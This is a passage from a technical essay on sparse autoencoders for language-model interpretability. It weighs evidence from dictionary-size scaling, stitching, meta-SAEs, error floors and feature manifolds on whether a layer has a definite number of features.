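Bussmann and colleagues also trained a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, of which an average of 32 were active per token. The first 2,304 latents accounted for 22 of these, which fits the idea that most active features come from a modest, general set. But doubling the dictionary from 18,432 to 36,864 latents still added about three active latents per token. Their comparison of dictionaries with 4,000 to 65,000 latents also doesn't settle whether the true number of features is smaller, because scores can stay stable while the latents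 keep changing.

Some of the latents still seem to be compounds. A second, smaller SAE trained on the latents' directions explained 42% of the variance in the largest Matryoshka dictionary, compared with 55% in a standard one. The shared structure grew with dictionary size in standard SAEs but stayed roughly constant in Matryoshka SAEs. The new objective thus seems to stop composition from increasing as dictionaries grow, without eliminating it.

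*Feature Hedging* includes a more direct test, though only on standard SAEs. The researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the new directions. As a control, they gave the original SAE the same extra training. Across dictionaries from 128 to 65,536 latents, the movement fell steeply with size but never reached zero. When they added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, it came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most to it represented "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

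If extra latents help mainly by reducing how many must be active, dictionary size should matter less when more latents can be active. According to the GPT-4 scaling formula, however, growing the dictionary from 10,000 to 131,072 latents lowers the error by about 0.11 with 32 active latents and by about 0.12 with 128, so the benefit does not shrink over this range. This is evidence against the artefact view, but it is not decisive, because even 128 may be fewer than the number of features present on a token in GPT-4.

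### Distinctions that the model uses

Some splits, such as the one between base64 latents for letters and digits, correspond to differences that matter for the model's predictions. Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with an uppercase "L". They do not consider this necessarily a problem, because one latent or two may be more useful depending on the purpose. If the model uses the distinction, merging the latents would hide part of what the model represents.

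A defender of the smaller number can reply that the model may use a distinction without having a separate feature for it. Twenty-six features for letters and two for case can identify all 52 combinations. The latent for "the" in texts on gravitation may be another such combination. One feature could raise the scores of all nouns after "the", and another could raise the scores of all words from physics. Since the model adds these increases together, "Lagrangian" would receive both and score higher than words that receive only one, even if the model had no feature for "the" in physics.

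The reply works less well for particular people and places. A sum of "physicist", "American" and "twentieth century" does not contain the facts of Richard Feynman's life. General features might be enough to pick him out, but a later layer would then have to detect that combination and retrieve the facts, and the combination could become a feature there even if it was not one before. A modest number of features is therefore more plausible for attributes that combine freely than for everything a model has memorised.

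The model may also use both levels. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, although the model may rely on the broad category. If it does, a standard SAE that keeps only the narrow latents would miss a real feature. But commas and question marks also affect the next word differently. If each of the three marks has its own component and all three share another, the layer has four features, one more than the split dictionary contains.

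## The view that dictionary size is a choice of resolution

A third view is that no dictionary size is right in itself. A dictionary of 1,000 latents describes a layer coarsely and one of 100,000 describes it finely, but both can be accurate, like maps of France at different scales. The number of features in the layer would then depend on the level of detail chosen, as the number of places shown on a map does. The main evidence for this view comes from Leask and colleagues, who tested whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units.

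### Three requirements

Canonical units must be unique, complete and atomic, so every training run and every sufficiently large dictionary should yield the same indivisible units, with none missing.

If an SAE met all three conditions, its number of latents would be the natural number of features in that layer. Leask and colleagues argue that no SAE does, whatever its size, because small dictionaries are incomplete and the latents of large ones are often not atomic.

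The evidence is mixed on whether SAEs of the same size learn the same latents. In GPT-2 small, 94% of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart in another of the same size, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. That is far more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the GPT-2 SAEs used an L1 penalty, and several latents could share a counterpart. In tests by Choi and colleagues on Pythia 160M, agreement varied with the type of SAE. With about 32 active latents, the average similarity of matched latents across seeds was 0.82 for SAEs with an L1 penalty, 0.78 for TopK and 0.67 for Matryoshka SAEs. It was only 0.51 for SAEs that select their active latents one at a time, although these had the best reconstruction.

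High agreement between dictionaries of the same size is consistent with the resolution view, since two surveyors who map a region at the same scale should produce similar maps. The view depends on whether dictionaries of different sizes contain the same units.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The smallest had 768 latents, and each of the others was twice the size of the one before, up to 98,304. The average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44, while the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

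Leask and colleagues compared these SAEs by a method they call stitching. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a researcher can insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one without retraining either. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds something the smaller SAE was missing, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the same thing and the sum now includes it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent.

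An idealised case shows where the boundary lies. Suppose an activation has length one and points exactly along a latent w from the larger SAE. The smaller SAE has only one relevant latent, whose cosine similarity with w is c, so its best reconstruction leaves a squared error of 1 − c². Inserting w at full strength adds the whole activation to that reconstruction, which then overshoots with a squared error of c². The insertion therefore reduces the error only if c² is less than a half, or c is below about 0.71.

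Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. They classed latents below a threshold, set at 0.7 for GPT-2, as novel and the rest as reconstruction latents. When they compared a dictionary of 1,536 latents with one of 768, 657 latents (43%) were novel and 879 (57%) were reconstruction latents. This method is imperfect, since 628 of the 657 novel latents lowered the error when inserted alone, but so did 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents.

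One of the novel latents is active on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher when this latent is active than when it is inactive, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher. Inserting all 657 novel latents lowers the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, which is about half of the difference in error between the two dictionaries.

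The reconstruction latents can replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary, but they can't just be added to it. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents with a similarity above the threshold and exchanged each linked group as a whole. They inserted the novel latents first and then exchanged the groups, moving step by step from 768 latents to 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and finally 12,288. Insertion raised the number of active latents, and the exchanges usually lowered it. Each doubling brought novel latents, so none of the four smaller dictionaries was complete. The same procedure worked for two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, though with a threshold of 0.4.

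A latent can count as novel and still be partly a compound of old ones, because in the idealised case the smaller SAE may already cover almost half of its squared length. The error test also measures what the smaller SAE leaves out on particular tokens. The SAE may leave something out because it has no latent for it, or because the sparsity penalty keeps a suitable latent inactive. Stitching is good evidence that small dictionaries miss information, but the 657 latents are not a count of missing features.

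### Taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggested that they were compounds. To look for the parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Each direction is one training example, which the meta-SAE learns to reconstruct from a few "meta-latents".

A meta-SAE trained on the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents had 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active for each direction, and explained 55% of the variance. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It decomposed a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

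A language model wrote explanations of the meta-latents, then used those explanations to identify the original latent among five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. Latents in a large dictionary therefore look at least partly like combinations of latents in a small one.

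The 55% is well above the roughly 5% that the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would explain for random directions in 768 dimensions. But shared structure can arise without composition. In the earlier example of three mathematical features, a meta-SAE could represent all three by their average and explain two thirds of each one's squared length, even though the example assumes they are separate features.

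The other 45% could be error from a meta-SAE with too few active meta-latents, or it could be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. In the second case, the Einstein latent would have a general part and a part specific to Einstein, so calling it a compound would be only partly right.

### Why larger dictionaries don't solve the problem

A dictionary could still pass if it became complete before its latents began to combine, but the GPT-2 results suggest that this doesn't happen. The dictionary of 1,536 latents already contains some that resemble several latents from a smaller dictionary, and increasing the size from 6,144 to 12,288 still adds novel ones. Over this range, a larger dictionary is therefore more complete, but more of its latents are combinations.

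Because features differ in frequency, a dictionary can contain latents for combinations of common features long before it has room for all the rare features. A latent for a common combination, such as a red triangle, may lower the training loss more by reducing the number of active latents across the dataset than a latent for a very rare shape would by reducing reconstruction error.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect splitting to continue. A combined latent for red triangles has a lower L1 penalty than separate latents for red and triangle. Dorrell (2026) points out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that a combined latent lowers the penalty whenever two latents with different directions are active together. With enough latents, a dictionary in which every activation has its own latent therefore achieves the lowest possible loss.

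Splitting can stop earlier than that. Activations on the same ray from the SAE's constant offset can share a latent, and those very close to the offset need none. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points that form a cross in two dimensions, only four latents became active, one for each arm. More generally, an extra latent cannot lower the loss once the dictionary reconstructs every activation to within a distance set by the sparsity penalty.

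This gives an optimal dictionary size, but not a natural number of features. Few activations in a language model are likely to lie on exactly the same ray, so with a weak penalty the optimal size would approach the number of tokens in the dataset. A stronger penalty or a different dataset would change the optimal size even if the model stayed the same. The result applies to ideal solutions under an L1 penalty, so it doesn't establish that TopK SAEs would split the same way.

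Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. They call the choice of size "subjective" and recommend trying several sizes on the task at hand. But they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they suggest looking for them with other methods. They studied only two language models, and none of their dictionaries had millions of latents.

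### Which sizes suit which tasks

If size is a choice of resolution, different sizes should work best for different tasks. Leask and colleagues tested their GPT-2 SAEs on probing, in which a simple classifier predicts a property of the text, such as its language or sentiment, from a single latent. The best size varied across the eight datasets, with no consistent trend.

They also tried a concept-removal test from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024). It sets the latents most relevant to one class, such as a profession, to zero and measures whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. Larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not at every step up in size.

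In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared a much broader set of over 200 SAEs of seven types. Their dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They added another concept-removal test, in which they trained a classifier to recognise professions using biased data where, for instance, every professor was male and every nurse was female. They then removed the latents most associated with gender and measured how much better the classifier recognised professions in balanced data.

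The table summarises their main results on size. The last column draws on an audit of the tests by Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

| Test | Most SAEs, as the dictionary grows | Matryoshka SAEs | Reliability of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | Better | Better | High |
| Explaining latents in words | Better | Better | Repeatable, but weak at separating similar SAEs |
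| Avoiding absorption | Worse | Slightly worse | Outside the audit |
| Removing a biased association | Worse | Mostly better | Fails basic checks |
| Probing with one latent | Little difference | Little difference | Better with 113 datasets than with 5 |

Karvonen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents. Larger dictionaries reconstructed better and their latents were easier to explain, but they had more absorption and scored lower on concept removal. Someone might therefore choose a large dictionary for a detailed inventory of a layer and a small one to get a single latent for a broad category.

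Part of the decline may come from undertraining the larger dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their own SAEs on 500 million tokens, regardless of dictionary size. Gao and colleagues' rule for GPT-4 implies that a dictionary 16 times larger needs about six times as many tokens to converge.

The evidence on concept removal is weaker still. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and checked whether the benchmark scores reflected how well the latents matched those features. In the biased-classifier test, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the trained SAEs, and better SAEs tended to get lower scores when the test removed 50 or more latents. Scores on the test based on separate classes had almost no relation to SAE quality when it removed ten latents. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents, which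 would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests, so they are a poor basis for preferring small dictionaries.

Probing is more reliable, but small differences can still be noise. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The single-latent scores of two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.035 to be distinguishable using five datasets, compared with 0.004 using 113.

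There is little direct evidence about how dictionary size affects steering, which means changing latents to control the model's output. The closest test in SAEBench, RAVEL, checks, for example, whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares probing and RAVEL for dictionaries of 16,000 to 524,000 latents, using an encoder that refines its choice of latents over several steps. Probing accuracy peaked within the first few steps, while RAVEL scores generally improved with more steps, so the best number of steps can depend on the task even when the dictionary size is fixed. Chanin cites work in which prompting controlled models better than SAEs did, so using no dictionary may be best for some purposes.

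The Matryoshka results complicate the argument from tasks, because a researcher may no longer need a small dictionary for broad categories if a better training method lets a large one keep its general latents. Some of the apparent need for different sizes would then come from a flaw in standard SAEs. However, a Matryoshka SAE avoids the choice of a single resolution by holding several at once, and the researcher still has to choose the sizes of the inner dictionaries.

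### Whether a failed search shows that there is nothing to find

An SAE may fail to find canonical units because the model has none, or because the SAE is designed to find the wrong thing. Shi and colleagues distinguish the width of the dictionary, which a researcher sets, from the number of features, which is unknown and doesn't change with the width.

The coloured shapes show how an SAE can fail even when the number of features is definite. If one of the shapes is extremely rare, stitching could show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete while a meta-SAE shows that the larger ones contain compounds. A researcher could get both results at every size they tried, even though the layer has six features by construction.

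Dorrell argues on theoretical grounds that feature splitting is probably not evidence that a network lacks hierarchies such as "dog" and "labrador", because dictionary learning would split them even if the network had them. If dictionary learning produces splitting whether or not canonical units exist, splitting is not evidence against them.

The meta-SAE result can even support the view that the true number of features is smaller. If the Einstein latent consists of general parts, those parts are candidates for the atomic units. A defender of the resolution view can reply that the researchers also chose the number of meta-latents. The 2,304 they used resemble the latents of a small SAE, and stitching shows that small SAEs are incomplete. The method also gives no reason to treat these meta-latents as the last level, since someone could train a third SAE on their directions to decompose them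 further.

A more general reply is that SAEs do recover planted features when those features occur independently, so the method can work. If repeatedly improved versions still found no stable set of latents in language models, it would become less likely that such a set exists. So far the results are only weak evidence against a natural number of features, because the improved methods still reward sparse reconstruction and could share the same bias. They are strong evidence against inferring that number from the size of an SAE.

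### Arbitrary and purpose-relative choices

Calling dictionary size "subjective" also doesn't imply that one size is as good as another. A choice is arbitrary if nothing favours any of the options, as with which side of the road a country drives on. When a choice is relative to a purpose, the facts favour one option once the purpose is fixed. For example, a hiker needs a map that shows footpaths, and a driver crossing France needs one that fits the whole route on a few pages, so either of them can choose the wrong scale.

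If a researcher wants one latent that is active on every word starting with S, they can measure which dictionaries have it. Two researchers who agree on the task and the test should agree on the answer, within the noise of the test. But this method can't identify a single dictionary size that is best for every task. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine their scores into a single number because the weights would be arbitrary.

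The comparison with maps does not rule out a definite number of features, however. France has a definite number of communes, its smallest administrative units, even though most maps leave out many of them. But the number of hills depends on how far the ground has to rise before it counts as a hill. In both cases, a map's scale depends on its purpose. Defenders of the resolution view therefore need evidence that features are like hills, and the most promising candidates are features that vary continuously.

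Someone who believes in a definite number can also argue that interpretability's central purpose is to explain how the model computes its outputs. The right units would then be the ones that later layers respond to, whatever dictionary size is convenient for probing or steering. The choice of units would be a question about the model, which researchers could investigate by changing activations and observing the effects. But if later layers respond to more than one level of detail, as in the punctuation example, the list of units has to include every level they use. That list could still be finite and definite, but it would not correspond to a single resolution.

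## Whether the levelling-off means that features are running out

Reconstruction error falls more and more slowly as dictionaries grow, and fits to this curve improve when they include a floor. This could mean that the largest dictionaries have captured nearly all of a layer's features, leaving little for new latents to represent. To judge this, we need to know what the error curve would look like for a layer with a finite number of features.

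### The error curve of a finite list of features

Suppose a layer has exactly M features with nearly perpendicular directions. Rank them by how much error a dictionary incurs by leaving each one out, which depends on how often the feature is present and how strong it is. Suppose also that this amount falls with rank i as i^(−(1 + a)). A dictionary with one latent for each of the n highest-ranked features then leaves the error from ranks n + 1 to M. For large n, adding these up gives

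L(n) = C·(n^(−a) − M^(−a)) + e, for n below M

L(n) = e, for n equal to M or larger

Here C is a constant and e is the background error, which remains even when every feature has a latent.

The assumption about ranks is plausible. If features are equally strong and a = 0.16, their frequency falls as i^(−1.16), slightly faster than under Zipf's law. Gao and colleagues measured the importance of latents by their average squared activity, which approximates each latent's effect on the error. The logarithm of this importance looked somewhat like a Laplace distribution, which would make the importance follow a power law at both extremes. However, latents may not correspond to features.

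The first formula equals C·n^(−a) + (e − C·M^(−a)), which is the power law that researchers already fit, with the term in parentheses as its floor. The curve therefore has the same shape below M whatever M is. A fit gives a single value for the floor, and infinitely many combinations of M and e produce that value.

The GPT-4 formula at k = 32 has a floor of 0.199. The table lists several layers that would all produce this floor.

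| Features in the layer (M) | Background error (e) | Fall in error over the last doubling before M |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.31 | 4.0% |
| 100 million | 0.27 | 3.2% |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 2.4% |
| 1 trillion | 0.22 | 0.9% |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | – |

These layers have identical error curves for dictionaries of fewer than 10 million latents. Only a knee at M, where the error stops falling, could distinguish them, and it would be hard to see. With a billion features, the error would fall by just 2.4% over the last doubling of dictionary size before M.

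A finite M lowers the fitted floor, because the formula subtracts C·M^(−a) from the background error. If there is no background error, the fitted constant is negative, and the curve bends down on logarithmic axes instead of levelling off. Each new latent removes as much error as it would under a pure power law, but less error remains because there are no features beyond M. With a = 0.16, the error at n = M/1,000 is already 33% below the pure power law, and the slope on logarithmic axes has steepened from −0.16 to about −0.24. At n = M/10, the error is 69% below the pure power law and the slope is about −0.52.

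The measured curves flatten instead. If features follow the assumed power law, a positive floor means the background error is at least that large, so at least 0.199 of GPT-4's normalised error comes from something other than missing features. The floor in the GPT-4 formula is an exponential, so it could not have come out negative. But a positive floor would not have improved the fit if the curve had been steepening.

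The rarest features may not follow the same power law as the common ones. If their contributions fall more slowly with rank, the curve can flatten even without any background error, because the remaining error is spread across a very large number of rare features and each new latent removes little of it. The levelling-off would then mean that many features remain to be found, which is almost the opposite of running out. This is close to Olah's suggestion that rare features resemble dark matter.

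### A small network without a knee

In a large language model, M may be too large for any dictionary to reach, which would explain why researchers have found no knee. This explanation is weaker for the digit classifiers in which Anthropic tried several dictionary-learning algorithms and found no "elbow" in the error. When few latents were active, a low error required about as many latents as images. A dictionary of that size can give nearly every image its own latent, so the error will be low whatever the network represents.

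The latents they found matched ways of drawing a whole digit. One seven can be slightly more slanted or wider than another, so it is always possible to add a template that fits a few images better. This would explain the lack of an elbow in the curve without assuming that many features remain undiscovered.

The researchers had also considered that the network might represent digits as combinations of edges, lines and loops, but they saw no latents for these parts. An SAE could have missed them for the same reason that it can learn one latent for red triangles instead of separate latents for red and triangle. The lack of an elbow is therefore better evidence against a short list of whole-digit templates than against a short list of parts.

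### Noise and a floor that may slowly fall

Gao and colleagues suggest another explanation for the floor. Activations may contain components with different amounts of structure, down to pure noise, and the error from less structured components may fall more slowly as the dictionary grows.

In the test on Gaussian noise, the error fell with an exponent of 0.04. At that rate, the error falls by 9% between 10,000 and 100,000 latents, while the reducible part of the GPT-4 error at k = 32 falls by 31%. If part of the GPT-4 error fell as slowly as the error on noise, it could easily look like a constant over that range.

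The floor can't be a limit for dictionaries of unlimited size, because a dictionary with a latent for every direction reconstructs every activation perfectly. The error may instead be falling very slowly. Suppose part of each activation is noise that fills D dimensions, and one active latent is available to represent it. The number of latents needed to cover every possible noise value to within a distance r grows as r^(−D). With n latents, the typical distance is therefore proportional to n^(−1/D) and the squared error to n^(−2/D).

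If the noise has an effective dimension of 100, the exponent is 0.02. A dictionary a thousand times larger reduces the error from noise by only 13%, and halving that error requires a dictionary about 10^15 times larger. No practical experiment could distinguish such a slow decline from a constant error.

If more active latents are available for the noise, the error can fall faster, because the number of possible combinations grows as n^k. The exponent could then be up to about k times as large. For the Gaussian test, with 768 dimensions and 32 active latents, this puts the exponent between about 0.003 and 0.08. The measured value of 0.04 is within that range.

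For Gemma 2, Zaher and colleagues compared a formula that has a constant floor with alternatives, including one that replaces the constant with a second power law. The constant did better at most layers, but a second power law with an exponent of 0.02 would fit almost equally well, and their criterion would penalise it for its extra parameter. The result shows that a constant adequately describes these dictionaries, but it doesn't show that the error would stop falling in larger ones.

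### More features than active latents

The error can also have a floor in a layer made entirely of discrete features. If 40 features are present on a token but only 32 latents may be active, a dictionary with one latent for every feature in the layer still has to leave out eight of the 40 features, so its error stays above zero.

There is some evidence that the floor arises because k is smaller than the number of features active on a token. The floor in the GPT-4 formula falls from 0.199 at k = 32 to 0.177 at k = 128. Gao and colleagues also found that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, and they suggest that more features are present there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate roughly 200 active latents for Gemma 2 2B, which suggests that common values of k may be too low. However, quadrupling k lowers the GPT-4 floor by only 11%, so a low k is probably not the whole explanation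 unless the number of features on a token is far above 128.

A limit on active latents would also make the knee harder to see, because latents for combinations of features would keep lowering the error beyond M. The change of slope would then be even smaller than in the table.

### Two parts of the error

The explanations so far are based on the shape of the curve. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself, mainly with the Gemma Scope SAEs. For each token, they subtracted the reconstruction from the activation to get an error vector. They fitted the linear map that best predicts the error vector from the activation, and called the predicted part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

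The split is useful because missing features should appear mostly as linear error. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for every feature except one, and the missing direction is perpendicular to all the others. The error is then the activation's component along that direction, which is a linear function of the activation. If the SAE gives an existing latent the wrong strength, the size of the error depends on which other latents are active, so a linear map usually can't predict it.

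The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE, and it explained less for larger dictionaries. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant for a given number of active latents. In the other layers studied this way, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat, but fewer SAEs were available for those layers. Increasing the number of active latents reduced the nonlinear error.

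In the two middle layers, almost all of the reduction in error from a larger dictionary was in the part where missing features should appear. This suggests that the dictionaries had not run out of features to find, and that at least some of the floor has another source.

Engels and colleagues also extrapolated the trends for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to larger dictionaries. The fitted floor for the total error was higher than the constant level of the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain however large the dictionary became. They attribute this remaining error to a dense component of the activations, meaning anything that a few directions can't represent, such as noise. On their account, the rest of the floor consists of errors that the SAE itself introduces.

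They tested the method on artificial activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions, so they knew all the directions. They removed some latents to imitate missing features, and added noise to either the activations or the SAE's output. The estimates of the dense component and of the SAE's own errors correlated with the amounts of added noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively.

The method failed on a second set of artificial activations, built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even without noise, the reconstruction and the linear prediction together left part of the activations unexplained, and this part was largest when about half of the directions were missing from the dictionary. With 25 directions per dimension, a linear map can't cleanly separate the missing features from the others, so some of their contribution counts as nonlinear error. Near its maximum, this contribution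 would also change little as the dictionary grew. A constant nonlinear error is therefore not conclusive evidence that the error contains no missing features.

Other tests found only modest differences between the linear and nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, where the two parts were of similar size. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and explanations of its latents scored about five percentage points lower. These results fit the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features, but one would expect a larger gap if it contained almost none.

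The nonlinear error also contains some information that the language model uses. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

The encoder could be causing the nonlinear error by often selecting the wrong latents. One test kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with a step-by-step search for a better combination of the same number of latents. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed, so most of that error doesn't seem to come from how the encoder selects latents. One remaining possibility is that the activations have a shape that a few fixed directions can't reproduce well.

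### Curved surfaces

Zaher and colleagues propose such an explanation. They measure the curvature and the intrinsic dimension of the surface that a layer's activations form. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally, and they estimate it from how much farther each activation's second-nearest neighbour is than its nearest. In the layers where they could fit a floor, the estimate is about 15 to 26, although the activation vectors have 2,304 or 3,584 entries.

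A fixed set of active latents can only reach points in a flat region. Near a point where this region touches the surface, the gap between them grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from that point. More active latents can capture some of the bending, but a 15-dimensional surface can bend in up to 120 further directions, too many for 50 active latents to cover.

Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at six layers, 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and higher intrinsic dimension also had higher floors. They call this evidence suggestive. If the order of the floors were random, it would match the order of the curvatures in both models one time in 36. The layers fall in the same order by curvature as by intrinsic dimension, so these data can't separate the effects of the two. Some of the widest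 dictionaries are undertrained, which can raise a fitted floor, although Gao and colleagues found a floor for GPT-4 in dictionaries trained to convergence.

To separate the two effects, they created 150 artificial surfaces in a space of 128 dimensions. Each began as a flat region with an intrinsic dimension between 4 and 16. They left 13 flat and bent the rest by adding waves of a chosen height. On every surface, they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and dictionary sizes from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule.

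The main analysis covers the 113 curved surfaces with an intrinsic dimension of at least 7. On surfaces with fewer dimensions, 32 active latents are enough to follow the main bending directions as well as the flat ones. The table gives R², the share of the variation between surfaces that each property accounts for.

| | Intrinsic dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error falls with dictionary size | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
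| Error at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Intrinsic dimension thus mainly determines how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, while curvature better predicts the error that remains at the largest size. On the flat surfaces, the remaining error was below 0.00002, as expected, because 32 active latents can span a flat region of 16 dimensions.

Points on these surfaces vary continuously, so the surfaces have no list of discrete features. The error still fell as the dictionary grew, and on curved surfaces some error remained at the largest dictionary size. Neither the falling error nor the remaining error is therefore evidence that a layer has a definite number of features. The experiment shows that curvature can leave some error, but not how much of the error floor in a language model is due to curvature.

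Zaher and colleagues use the error at 4,096 latents as a stand-in for the floor but explicitly do not equate it with the limit for an infinitely large dictionary. They leave open whether the remainder in Gemma would persist in that limit, because answering this would take many more dictionary sizes at each layer. In an appendix, however, they argue that when few latents are active, curvature leaves some error no matter how many latents the dictionary has.

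This argument is hard to reconcile with the fact that a dictionary with a latent for every direction has no error. As the latents become denser, every activation gets closer to a point that the dictionary reconstructs exactly, so the error due to curvature shrinks. If the activations lie on a circle centred on the SAE's offset and one latent is active at a time, each doubling of the number of evenly spaced latents cuts the squared error to about a quarter, and the error approaches zero.

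The same improvement takes far more latents on a surface with many dimensions. Halving the distance between neighbouring latents takes about 33,000 (2^15) times as many on a 15-dimensional surface, and about 67 million (2^26) times as many on a 26-dimensional one. Curvature therefore better explains an error that falls too slowly to measure than one that never falls.

### Calculating the number from the floor

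If researchers could measure the background error independently, they could calculate the number of features from the fitted floor. With B for the floor, the formula B = e − C·M^(−a) gives

M = (C/(e − B))^(1/a)

The result is very sensitive to the background error e. In the GPT-4 formula at k = 32, an e of 0.25 gives about 1 billion features, 0.24 gives about 4 billion, and 0.26 gives about 350 million.

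Researchers have come closest to measuring the background separately by splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts, but this doesn't provide the missing number. The nonlinear error is only part of the background, and Engels and colleagues estimate the dense part from the fitted floor. Using their estimate to calculate M would be circular, because the estimate rests on the assumption that all missing features disappear from the error as the dictionary grows without limit.

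The formula also assumes the background stays constant. If a background of 0.2 fell with an exponent of 0.02, it would drop by about 0.018 between 131,072 and 16.8 million latents. That drop is almost twice the 0.01 difference that changes the estimate from 1 billion features to 4 billion.

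## Whether added latents find new features or cover old ones more finely

An added latent can lower the reconstruction error by representing a feature that the dictionary was missing or by taking over part of a feature that other latents already cover. Only the first brings the dictionary closer to a complete list of features.

### One circle and many latents

A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a continuous curve or surface, like the weekdays in Olah's example. If the curve is a circle, it spans two dimensions, so no single latent can represent it.

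Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius one. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each latent became active on a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly. The loss kept falling until the SAE had dozens of latents, although the data contained only one feature. Covering a manifold with latents that each respond to a small part of it is called tiling.

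Much of the reduction in loss comes from a lower sparsity penalty. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point on the circle, but most points need two of them. A latent pointing straight at one of those points lowers the penalty, as a combined latent does for red triangles. If evenly spaced latents reconstruct each point exactly from the two nearest directions, the average total strength is 1.27 with 4 latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24.

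### How a dictionary shares out its latents

Using another latent to tile a common manifold, such as a circle, more finely reduces the loss slightly on many tokens, while using it for a rare feature reduces the loss a lot on very few tokens. To work out where the next latent goes, Michaud and colleagues adapted Ari Brill's model of neural network scaling.

They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of activation space. Feature absorption violates these assumptions, as they acknowledge, but the assumptions make the total loss a simple sum:

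L = p₁·L₁(n₁) + p₂·L₂(n₂) + …

Here pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th most common feature, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it is present. The nᵢ add up to the dictionary size n.

If every feature is a single direction, each needs only one latent. If feature frequencies also fall as i^(−(1+a)), the reducible error falls as n^(−a), as in the earlier calculation for a finite list of features.

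For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on each feature falls as nᵢ^(−b). A small b means that the loss falls slowly and the manifold can absorb many latents. In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so one more latent must be worth the same everywhere. That gain is b·pᵢ·nᵢ^(−(1+b)). Setting it equal for all features gives

nᵢ = K·i^(−g), with g = (1 + a)/(1 + b)

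where K is the number of latents that the most common feature receives. Let D be the number of features that get at least one latent. The last of them gets about one, so K is about D^g and

n ≈ D^g·(1 + 2^(−g) + 3^(−g) + … + D^(−g))

The outcome depends on whether the sum in parentheses keeps growing as D grows.

- If a is below b, then g is below 1 and the sum grows roughly as D^(1−g)/(1 − g). This makes n about D/(1 − g), so the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, for example, there is one feature for every four latents. The missing features contribute an error of about D^(−a), and the error on the features already found shrinks at the same rate, so the total falls as n^(−a).
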